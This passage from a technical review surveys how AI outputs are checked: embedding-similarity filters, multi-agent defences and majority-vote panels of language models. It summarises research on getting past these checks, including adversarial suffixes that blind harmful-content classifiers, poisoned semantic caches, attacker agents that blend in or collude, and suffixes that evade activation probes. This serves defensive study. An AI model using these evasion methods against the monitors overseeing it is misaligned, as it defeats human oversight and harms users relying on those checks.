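where d runs over the documents, and rejects the response if S is above a threshold. An operator with a collection of past attacks can do the reverse and reject any text that lies too close to one of them. When several agents answer the same question, the check can average their vectors and reject the answers farthest from this centre, although one extreme vector can drag an average a long way, which is why some systems use a median instead. An operator can also train a small classifier on vectors labelled harmless or harmful and let it learn a boundary between the two groups.

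A classifier trained on embeddings of known attacks can miss attacks that differ from its training examples. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for agents that browse the web, trained a classifier on the embeddings of one family of prompt injections. The classifier detected 90% of new samples from that family and none from any other. Attackers phrase their injections differently, so the embeddings of one family give little indication of where those of another will lie. A check against known-good texts needs no attack examples, but it also rejects harmless outputs that are unusual.

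These checks are attractive mainly because they need little computation. Having a second language model read every answer doubles the computation, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, while a small classifier on embeddings adds little. The results are also repeatable. The same encoder gives the same text the same vector, up to rounding, so an operator can rerun a disputed decision. This helps attackers too, because a text that passes once will keep passing until the operator changes the encoder or the threshold.

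### Different meanings with nearly the same vector

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how much negating a sentence changes its embedding. In one example, nine encoders compared a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a paraphrase and a negated copy. Similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negated copy. Eight of the nine encoders gave the negated copy a higher score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

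Cao then took a public collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For each pair, he tested whether the first sentence's embedding was closer to that of its partner or that of its own negation. When people had rated a pair between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.6% of cases, averaged over the encoders. Even among pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in only 77.3% of cases. A threshold loose enough to accept most honest rewordings will therefore accept many simple negations too.

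The problem may be worse in long texts, where a single "not" is a small part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, another encoder. Two versions of a long sentence about research grants differed by two words that barely affect the meaning, and their similarity was 0.96. Negating one version raised the similarity to 0.98. This is one hand-picked pair, but it fits Cao's broader measurements.

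Cao's remedy keeps the encoder but reweights its dimensions. The method uses sets of three texts (an original, a paraphrase and a negation) to calculate how much each dimension helps to rank the paraphrase above the negation, then gives the helpful dimensions exponentially larger weights. This improved results on negation tests significantly. However, the weights are meant only for tasks in which negation matters, and other edits, such as a changed account number or recipient, would need their own training examples.

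A wrong fact can be just as hard to detect. Sinha tested a check that averaged three scores, including the cosine score S, on four sets of answers, some faithful to a source document and some not. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of the unfaithful answers, then counted how many faithful answers the check also rejected.

| Test set | Origin of the false answers | False answers caught | Faithful answers rejected |
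|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| RAGTruth | Written by several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to produce, so a developer might well test the check on them, and it would look perfect. On HaluEval, where the errors are subtle, the cosine score alone also rejected every faithful answer, and so did OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large encoder.

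GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, did much better on the same data, catching 67% of HaluEval's false answers and rejecting 7% of the faithful ones. By Sinha's estimate, an embedding check set to catch 67% would reject about 78% of faithful answers, which is worse than chance because flagging answers at random would reject only 67%. The paper is a single-author preprint. The confidence interval for the judge's 7% rejection rate, 3.4% to 13.7%, suggests a sample of only about 100 faithful answers, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. HaluEval may also be an unusually hard test, because its creators asked ChatGPT to write false answers and kept the most plausible ones.

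### Diluting a payload

An attacker can also hide a harmful passage inside a long harmless text. Suppose that an encoder simply averaged the vectors of a text's parts, weighted by their length. Let a be the unit vector of the harmless part and b the unit vector of an unrelated payload, at right angles to a. A text with 95 parts harmless material and 5 parts payload then has the vector v = 0.95a + 0.05b, and

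cos(v, a) = 0.95 / √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

A small payload barely lowers the cosine because the drop is roughly proportional to the square of the payload's share of the text. If that share is p, the cosine is roughly 1 − ½(p / (1 − p))² for small p. Under this model, the payload could fill almost a quarter of the text before the cosine fell below 0.95, and almost a third before it fell below 0.9.

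Real encoders process all the words together rather than averaging the parts in this way, so a short command can alter how the network represents the words around it and may move the vector further than its length suggests. They also rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of zero. Liang and colleagues found that the average similarity between different encyclopaedia entries ranged from 0.36 to 0.81, depending on the encoder. If the payload in the example had a similarity of 0.7 to the harmless part, the averaging model would give 0.9993, making the payload even harder to detect.

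Embedding each sentence separately would limit dilution, because the payload would have to pass the check by itself. But each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, and a harmful sentence can still have an embedding close to that of a harmless one, as a sentence and its negation can.

### Attacks aimed at the encoder

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker with full access to a model's weights can use gradients to build texts that are unrelated to a target text but that the model scores as similar to it. The model classified such texts as paraphrases of Quora questions with 97% confidence on average. In document search, inserting them into irrelevant documents moved the documents' median rank from 1,000 to about 10. A program that summarises an article by picking out its most relevant sentence chose the inserted text every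 time.

Many of these texts were gibberish, which a perplexity filter could catch, so Song and colleagues also built more natural ones, which succeeded less often. In a task where the model picks the best reply in a dialogue, the gibberish ranked first 99% of the time and the natural texts 86%.

Liang and colleagues looked for short suffixes that would work on any text, whereas Song and colleagues built a new text for each target. Liang's group found that encoders place text vectors close to a common mean instead of spreading them evenly over all directions. A suffix that pushes a text towards this mean makes it more similar to all other texts. Other suffixes push a text away from its original position, so that it no longer resembles texts with the same meaning. On a small encoder, sentence-t5-base, the search took 13 seconds on one graphics processor without access to the weights and 72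 seconds with gradients. Trying the whole vocabulary took 16 hours.

Liang and colleagues tested the suffixes on classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests and answers from their embeddings. The table shows the range of AUROC across three types of classifier, all using a much larger encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct.

| Suffix | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86–0.88 | 0.78–0.83 |
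| Found on the same encoder | 0.41–0.62 | 0.16–0.23 |
| Found on sentence-t5-base | 0.43–0.69 | 0.25–0.33 |

Where the AUROC is below 0.5, the classifier ranked harmful text as less suspicious than harmless text. The suffix found with the small encoder worked almost as well as the one found with the target encoder, so an attacker may not need access to the target. Attacking the check on answers is harder in practice, because the attacker has to get the main model to add the suffix to its own output. Liang and colleagues report cases where this worked on commercial chatbots, but they don't give success rates.

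The defence subtracts the mean embedding from every vector and rescales the result to unit length. On sentence-t5-base, this removed much or all of the damage and also improved the classifiers' results on text without a suffix. However, the test was static because it used suffixes found on the uncorrected encoder. An attacker who knew about the correction could search for new suffixes with it in place.

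Semantic caches, which use embeddings in a related way, provide evidence from deployed services. A semantic cache stores earlier questions with their answers, and reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough to a stored one. An embedding check makes the same comparison against known-good texts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, tried to plant malicious entries that another user's harmless question would match. They could not see the encoder, its scores or the threshold, so they used a public encoder as a stand-in and response times to tell whether a question had matched.

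The attack made 83% to 87% of harmless questions match a planted entry in an open-source cache, 78% to 81% on Amazon's service and 87% to 88% on Microsoft's. Without the attack, none matched. Each test used only 50 questions, but the rates are high enough that the small sample matters little. When the stand-in encoder was the same as the target's, 92% to 94% of questions matched. With a different encoder, 50% to 87% matched, and the rate was higher when the two encoders had similar designs. Keeping the choice of encoder secret therefore gives limited protection. Adding a secret string to every text before encoding it lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points.

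Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain these results by comparing embeddings with cryptographic hashes, which turn a text into a short code. A secure hash changes unpredictably when a single character changes, so an attacker cannot steer a text towards a chosen code. An encoder is useful only if it gives similar texts similar vectors, so it lacks this protection. A cache saves money only when questions match, which favours a loose similarity threshold. A verifier could use a stricter one, but it would then reject more harmless outputs.

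### Why a margin leaves room for an attacker

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, prove a general result, under two assumptions, about checks that score embeddings. Such a check gives each vector h a score s(h) and accepts h when s(h) ≥ 0. Let B be the set of vectors that harmless messages can have, and dist(h, B) the distance from h to that set.

- The score is L-Lipschitz, meaning that |s(u) − s(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v. Moving a vector by a distance t therefore changes its score by at most Lt.
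- Every harmless message scores at least γ, where γ > 0. This γ is the margin.

The conclusion is that the check must accept every vector within a distance γ/L of B, whatever the text behind it means. The proof takes two lines. For any vector h and any z in B,

s(h) ≥ s(z) − L‖h − z‖ ≥ γ − L‖h − z‖.

Choosing z as close to h as possible gives s(h) ≥ γ − L · dist(h, B), so s(h) ≥ 0 whenever dist(h, B) ≤ γ/L.

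Suppose γ = 0.4 and L = 2. The check then accepts everything within 0.2 of a harmless vector. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98, which the negated sentence about research grants reached.

The Lipschitz assumption is mild because linear classifiers always satisfy it and most neural networks do over the range of inputs they receive. But if L is very large, the guaranteed region is tiny. The margin assumption is stronger because it requires the check to accept every possible harmless message by a margin, so a single false positive violates it. The same proof still works for individual messages, though. A harmless message that scores 0.4 has its own accepted region, and an attacker needs to imitate only one such message.

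The theorem is about vectors, so it does not guarantee that any harmful text has an embedding in the accepted region, although the measurements of negation and the attacks on encoders make this likely. The theorem also does not establish how large γ/L is in a real check. Zhang, Zheng and Chen argue, based on earlier research into how classifiers learn, that training on attacks that are easy to tell apart from harmless messages produces a wide accepted region. They do not report γ or L for any defence. An operator could narrow the region, but the margin also keeps the check from rejecting harmless messages that differ slightly from the training examples.

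### Two defences for groups of agents

Zhang, Zheng and Chen tested their argument on two defences for groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. One of these, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), embeds each agent's messages and builds a graph with agents as points and messages as links. A graph neural network, which updates each agent's vector using those of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that an attacker controls that agent. The network learns from conversations in which the attacked agents are labelled. When it flags an agent, G-Safeguard cuts that agent's outgoing links for the next round.

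*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) does not need labelled attacks. Its network compresses the conversation's vectors and links, then reconstructs them. It should reconstruct common patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large error gives an agent a high anomaly score. The software removes the agent with the highest score before the next round. The theorem applies less directly to this step, because removal depends on how an agent ranks against the others, not on a fixed threshold.

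G-Safeguard performs well against static attacks. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered attack success rates by about 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the attack. *SAIGuard* (2026), which presents a rival defence, found that G-Safeguard cut the average success rate across four types of attack from 34.6% to 17.4%. It did best against attacks through the agents' tools, where the rate fell from 54.1% to 18.1%, and worse against false entries in the agents' memory, where it fell from 51.2% to 39.7%.

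### Attackers who blend in

In the experiment by Zhang, Zheng and Chen, Byzantine members of the group try to steer it towards a chosen wrong answer. The baseline was an obvious attack of the kind found in earlier tests, in which the attacker argues forcefully for the wrong answer and mentions no alternative. The researchers compared it with three "near-benign" attacks. Slow Drift starts with an ordinary message and moves towards the wrong answer over several rounds. Benign Wrapper dilutes a short instruction by adding it to a longer harmless message. Chaos Seeding encourages the honest agents to disagree, so that their vectors spread out and the attacker's no longer stands apart.

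The groups ran on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B or GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (difficult reasoning problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All columns after the first two show the average under the three near-benign attacks. The last column is for a filter based on token confidence, which Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose as an alternative.

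| Model and task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | 65.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 32.6 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 77.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, BBH | 67.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 79.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
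| Qwen3-4B, BBH | 88.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 76.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 93.2 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BBH | 73.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

On BBH with LLaMA-3.1-8B, both embedding defences did worse than no defence, G-Safeguard by 15 points and GUARDIAN by 18. This can happen if a defence removes honest agents and so leaves the attacker with a larger share of the discussion.

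The other results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GUARDIAN lowered accuracy in seven of the nine rows. G-Safeguard raised it in six, but two of those gains were half a point or less and could easily be due to chance. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, G-Safeguard recovered 8.7 of the 10.6 points lost to the attacks.

Averaging over the near-benign attacks also hides what an attacker gives up by being inconspicuous, but the separate results for MMLU with LLaMA-3.1-8B show it.

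| Defence | Obvious attack | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| G-Safeguard | 42.4 | 43.4 | 30.2 | 44.2 |
| GUARDIAN | 34.2 | 32.6 | 30.2 | 35.0 |
| Confidence filter | 62.4 | 62.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |

Without a defence, the obvious attack does the most damage. An attacker who knew which defence was in use would pick the attack with the lowest accuracy in that defence's row of the table. The group's accuracy would then be 21.4% with no defence, 30.2% with either embedding defence and 46.8% with the confidence filter. The embedding defences therefore still add about nine points, but the table covers only four attacks, and a better one could lower any of these figures.

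Embedding defences struggle because an attacker's message can be as close to an honest one as two disagreeing honest messages are to each other. Under the obvious attack, the average cosine distance between an attacker's message and an honest one was 0.236. Under Benign Wrapper it fell to 0.156, while two honest agents who disagreed were 0.162 apart. A distance threshold strict enough to reject most of the attacker's messages would therefore also reject much honest disagreement. Honest dispersion, the distance between the embeddings of honest outputs, limits how strict any such check can be. Chaos Seeding exploits this limit by raising the distance between disagreeing honest agents to 0.239, which is more than the 0.205 between the attacker's messages and honest ones.

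Zhang, Zheng and Chen also measured how well an embedding score separated attackers from honest agents, apparently as an AUROC. Under the obvious attack, the value was 0.94 in the first round and 0.90 in the third. Under the near-benign attacks, it started at 0.60 and fell to 0.50, which is chance. The value falls because honest agents repeat what the attackers wrote, which makes all the messages more alike. The repetition spreads faster when more agents can read each other's messages. The group ended with the attacker's answer on 16% of questions in the sparsest random network and on 48% when every agent was connected to every other.

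These attacks are adaptive in design, since they target a known weakness of embedding checks, but they may be far from optimal. The mathematical description has the attacker keep each message's vector within a set distance of the honest ones, but the published example is a prompt that tells a model to write like the other agents, with no step that measures a vector. An attacker who optimised the vectors directly, as in the attack on semantic caches, could probably get closer to the honest messages.

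### Token confidence as another signal

The confidence filter uses information that the final text does not contain. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where v runs over the possible tokens, is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many seem plausible. The filter averages the highest entropies in a message and converts the result into a confidence score. It can then withhold messages with low scores, or attach the score to each message and tell the other agents to give less weight to uncertain ones.

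This filter gave the highest accuracy under attack in all nine rows of the main table. Without an attack, it never lowered accuracy by more than two points. Under the near-benign attacks, however, its score for separating attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 to 0.55 by the third round when the software withheld no messages. When the software withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the score was still 0.75 in the third round.

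Confidence is an imperfect sign of honesty, since an honest agent may be uncertain about a hard question and an attacker's model may be confident in a false claim. The filter also needs trustworthy token probabilities. In the experiment, the defender computes the scores from the models' own probabilities, but if the agents ran on different firms' machines, a Byzantine agent could report false probabilities.

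None of the attacks in the study is designed to raise the attacker's confidence score, so all of them are static with respect to this filter. An adaptive attacker would look for messages that are close to the honest ones in embedding space and also have high confidence scores.

The closest test of such an attack used a different internal signal. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) trained a small classifier on the activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt) in one layer of Qwen3-4B. The classifier caught every plain prompt injection in the test at a 5% false positive rate. When an attacker with access to the weights optimised a suffix against it, detection fell to 48% and the model still obeyed the injections.

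The same suffix barely affected a separate classifier that reads only the text. Its detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. Combining the two signals would therefore have stopped some of these attacks, but the suffix targeted only one signal, and an attacker who knew about both could optimise against both. Apparently no one has tested token confidence even against an attack that targets it alone.

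## Majority voting and agreement between models

The reasoning behind consensus checks dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that adding members to a jury makes its majority more likely to be right, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and the members make their mistakes independently. An attacker can break either condition, by making the models wrong more often than right or by making them wrong on the same inputs.

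### One model many times, or several models once

In the simplest consensus check, the software asks a single model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and takes the most common final answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. It suits answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, extends the idea to free text. A second model groups the sampled answers by meaning, and the software computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities, much as the confidence filter does for the possible next tokens. The entropy is zero when all the samples have the same meaning, and a high value suggests that the model is guessing.

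Both methods measure how consistently one model answers, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. If training or a document in the prompt has led the model to a false answer, most of the samples will repeat the error. Asking several separately trained models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### A jury that never reads the candidates

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested agreement between models on seven sets of questions. For each question, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions. Three models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, then each solved the question once without seeing the candidates or each other's work. The software chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most answers from these three models. Liu compared this method with self-consistency, which picks the most common of the twelve answers, and with a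 single-model verifier, in which Qwen3-235B scored each of its own candidates from 0 to 10.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method chose a correct answer. The last column shows the result for a perfect selector, which chooses a correct candidate whenever there is one. The first four tests and GSM8K cover mathematics, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with up to ten options per question.

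| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Model scores its own candidates | Jury of other models | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
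| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

The jury did best on every test. Its largest gain over self-consistency, 20 points on AIME 2024, amounts to six questions out of 30, and its gain on GPQA could be due to chance. The seven-point gain on OlympiadBench is more reliable because that test has 674 questions.

Qwen3-235B did not benefit from scoring its own candidates, and on five of the seven tests its most common answer would have done better. Liu concludes that a model cannot judge between its own candidates, because the blind spots that produced an error also affect the score. A repeat with candidates from DeepSeek-V3.2 gave similar results. However, unlike the self-scoring model, the jury uses other models and has them solve the problem instead of grading a solution. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences because Liu did not have Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade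 Qwen's candidates, which would be closer to how operators use a judge. Liu also concedes that a more elaborate prompt might narrow the gap.

The simplest way to use such a panel as a verifier is to accept an answer only if all the models agree on it. Liu reports how often four models agreed when they answered the questions directly, and how often they were right when they agreed. Those figures let us calculate how this rule would have performed on the panel's most common answer. The last row is for HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, where two programs agree if they produce the same outputs on the same roughly 25 inputs.

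| Test | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 53% |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 12% |
| OlympiadBench | 85% | 33% |
| GPQA | 95% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | 74% | 26% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 5% |
| HumanEval+ | 53% | 6% |

Agreement among all four models would be a useful verifier on MATH-500. On MMLU-Pro, however, 30% of the answers on which all four agreed were wrong. Liu calls the rate of unanimous error the shared-error floor, because no agreement threshold can detect these cases. GPQA had six such cases. In two, the grading program had wrongly failed the answers because of their format. In the other four, the models had applied the same textbook convention or made the same omission.

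On AIME 2024, a panel of different models found more correct answers than repeated samples of one model. But agreement among the single model's samples better predicted which answers were right, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher than agreement across the panel. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, predicting which are right may matter more than finding more correct ones.

Asking four models takes four calls per question, so Liu also tested a cascade. Two models with published weights answer first, and the cascade accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, it asks the other two. On all five tests Liu reports for it, the cascade was exactly as accurate as the full panel. It used 2.07 calls per question on GSM8K, 2.22 on MATH-500, and between 3.20 and 3.40 on AIME and GPQA, which is 15% to 48% fewer than the full panel.

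None of these experiments includes an attack on the panel. The cascade would be weaker than the full panel under attack because an attacker would need to fool only two models and could use their published weights to run a gradient-based search.

### How an attacker changes the count

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five members is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three members are, which has the probability

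10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If an attacker controls two of the five members and has both vote for the wrong answer, all three honest members must be right for the majority to be right, which has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Members | Controlled by the attacker | Right votes needed from honest members | Majority right |
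|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 of 5 | 94% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 0 | 4 of 7 | 97% |
| 7 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 74% |
| 7 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 41% |

If an attacker controls one member of a panel of five, the panel is hardly more accurate than a single honest model. If the attacker controls two, the panel's accuracy is 51%, and the operator would do better to ask one honest model, which is 80% accurate. Adding two honest members raises the panel's accuracy to 74%, still below that of the single model.

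These figures are for questions with two possible answers, where every honest mistake adds a vote to the attacker's side. If a question has many possible answers and honest mistakes never coincide, the right answer only needs more votes than the colluders have. In a panel of seven with two colluders, three right votes would then be enough, so the panel would choose correctly 94% of the time instead of 74%. This improvement doesn't apply to deciding whether to allow a tool call, because that question has only two possible answers.

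An attacker can mislead a panel without controlling any of its members by writing a page that they all read. If the page misleads the whole panel 30% of the time and otherwise has no effect, a majority of five is right in 0.7 × 94%, or 66%, of cases. A larger panel comes closer to 70% but cannot exceed it. If the page instead misleads members separately, so that each is right only 40% of the time, adding members makes the panel less accurate. The majority is then right 32% of the time with five members and 17% with 21.

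### Errors that models share

Even without an attacker, separately trained models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

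Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a well-written wrong option attracts people too, but similarity between the models also contributes. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. An operator who builds a panel from the most accurate models available may therefore be choosing the ones whose errors coincide most.

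Liu measured a related quantity, the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. It averaged 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. To work out what this does to a panel, Liu treats some questions as harder than others, so that the chance of a right answer varies from question to question around an average a. With the difficulty following a beta distribution, the chance that all M members are wrong is

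∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.47, four members are all wrong on 6.4% of questions, compared with 0.16% if they were independent. Under the same model, a majority vote of five is right on 82% of two-way questions, so the four extra members add only about two points to the accuracy of one. With independent members, the vote would be right on 94%. The jury's large gains came mainly on open-ended mathematics, where models that fail on the same question can still give different wrong answers, so that no wrong answer gets a majority.

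Correlation also has a benefit, because correlated members tend to be correct at the same time. If an attacker controls two of the five members, the other three are all correct 66% of the time under Liu's model, compared with 51% if their errors were independent.

### Attacks that work on several members

Whether a diverse panel resists attack depends on how often an attack that works on one model also works on the others. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, attacks found against one model worked on other models in only 11.8% of trials. An attack that has already succeeded against one member of a panel of five needs two more for a majority. If it has an independent 11.8% chance of working on each of the other four, it wins the majority about 7% of the time. But attacks transferred most often from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 26 of 36 trials (72%) succeeded. At that rate, the attack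 would win the majority 93% of the time.

The attacker had developed these attacks against a single model. An attacker who knows the members of the panel can test each draft on all of them and keep the drafts that work on most. An attacker can also exploit some weaknesses without any search. The near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested got past judges from several companies, although at very different rates.

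A group of agents can all make the same error even without an attacker. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how more than 80 agents searched for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They reported what looked like a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker recover a secret by sending many tampered messages and learning from the program's responses whether each one decrypts to something correctly formatted. Ten agents, including a senior one that acted as arbiter, reviewed the finding, and all ten wrongly confirmed it.

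The flaw did not exist. Another agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have had no difference to observe. The reviewers had all assumed that correct formatting meant the program had recovered the real key. With a tampered message, the program instead recovers a wrong key, which fails a later check in the same way as an incorrectly formatted message.

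Agarwal writes in the introduction that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but the detailed account describes only the ten reviewers unanimously confirming it. Agents in the same project also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent with a different assignment later found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. These cases come from one researcher's project, so they can't show how often unanimous groups are wrong. Agarwal concludes that unanimity alone should not raise confidence in a finding and that an agent should run a test before anyone reports it.

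### Silent votes and discussion

In a silent vote, an attacker who controls one member has one vote. If the members read each other's arguments first, that member can also change how the others vote.

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) tested this early on and found that an adversary in a group of collaborating models lowered the models' individual accuracy by up to 30%. The adversary's persuasiveness was important to its success. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found similar results with a single adversary that argued coherently and confidently for wrong answers. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

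In both studies, adding members or rounds of debate did not reliably help. In the earlier arithmetic for a silent vote, one controlled member takes 12 points from a panel of five but only 7 from a panel of seven, because its single vote counts for less as the panel grows. In a debate, a persuasive argument reaches every member, however many there are. Kraidia and colleagues also found that giving models retrieved documents could strengthen the attack, because even poor-quality documents made flawed arguments look better supported. Simple warnings in the prompt were not a reliable defence.

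A model that rarely changes its verdict can lead the others in a debate into its own errors, even when no model is adversarial. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counted how often one model's reasoning caused another to change its verdict. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three models, yet it changed Qwen-VL's verdict 324 times and revised its own in only 1.3% of cases.

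Some systems try to limit debate to the cases that need it. In *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, the agents first answer separately and debate only if the share that agrees is below a threshold such as 0.8. This gives an attacker some control over when a debate happens. In a panel of four, one dissenting vote lowers agreement to 0.75 and starts a debate. In a panel of five, one dissenting vote leaves agreement at exactly 0.8, so the attacker would need a second dissenter, who could be an honest agent with doubts. It would be safer to block cases that fall below the threshold or send them to a person.

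### When every adviser is hostile

*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested an extreme case of collusion. An AI doctor answered 50 questions about common medicines while four assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment, citing invented safety concerns and new protocols. The doctor's prescription differed from the reference answer in 98% to 100% of cases. When another agent checked the prescription against guidelines, the rate fell to zero.

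Both results are weaker than they look. Of the three versions of the doctor, one was a script that always adopted the assistants' view if more than three agreed, so its 100% failure rate follows from its design. Another version, which reasoned for itself, often named the right medicine with a different dose, and Bashir and colleagues counted any difference in dose as a successful attack. They report no test without hostile assistants, so the doctor might have made many of these dosing errors anyway. In a smaller trial on single questions, this version failed with only two hostile assistants, while the version told to follow the majority did not.

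The verifier's perfect score is also unsurprising, because the verifier had access to the reference answers. An operator with a reliable reference answer for every question would have little need for a panel. The study does illustrate a limit of consensus checks, though, since no method of counting votes can recover an answer that none of the voters gives.

### Weighing reasons instead of counting heads

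A verifier could examine the models' reasoning instead of counting their votes, since a group of models can be unanimously wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Voting treats each answer as independent evidence, but models with similar training data often repeat the same false intermediate claim, which they call "confabulation consensus". Counting votes also discards the reasoning that would reveal the mistake.

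Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and embeds them. It merges steps that different agents take from the same point if their embeddings are close enough, and otherwise starts a new branch. This produces a tree with the shared reasoning as its trunk. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the steps before it and the first few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on cases in which the majority was wrong and a minority was right, so that it would give less weight to popularity.

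AgentAuditor was on average about three points more accurate than majority voting across four tests and five ways of organising the agents. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read every agent's full reasoning. The next table separates questions that the majority answered correctly from those that only a minority did. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems.

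| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The figures for voting follow from how the researchers divided the questions. On GSM8K, the auditor overturned 2.7% of correct majorities and recovered 65.4% of correct minorities, so it improves on voting if there is more than one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC, the ratio is about one to ten. The judge's 6.7% on GSM8K is doubtful, because the paper's text puts AgentAuditor's lead over the judge at about nine points on both tests. All the agents were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains over voting shrank as the models improved, to less than one point on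 GSM8K with Qwen-7B.

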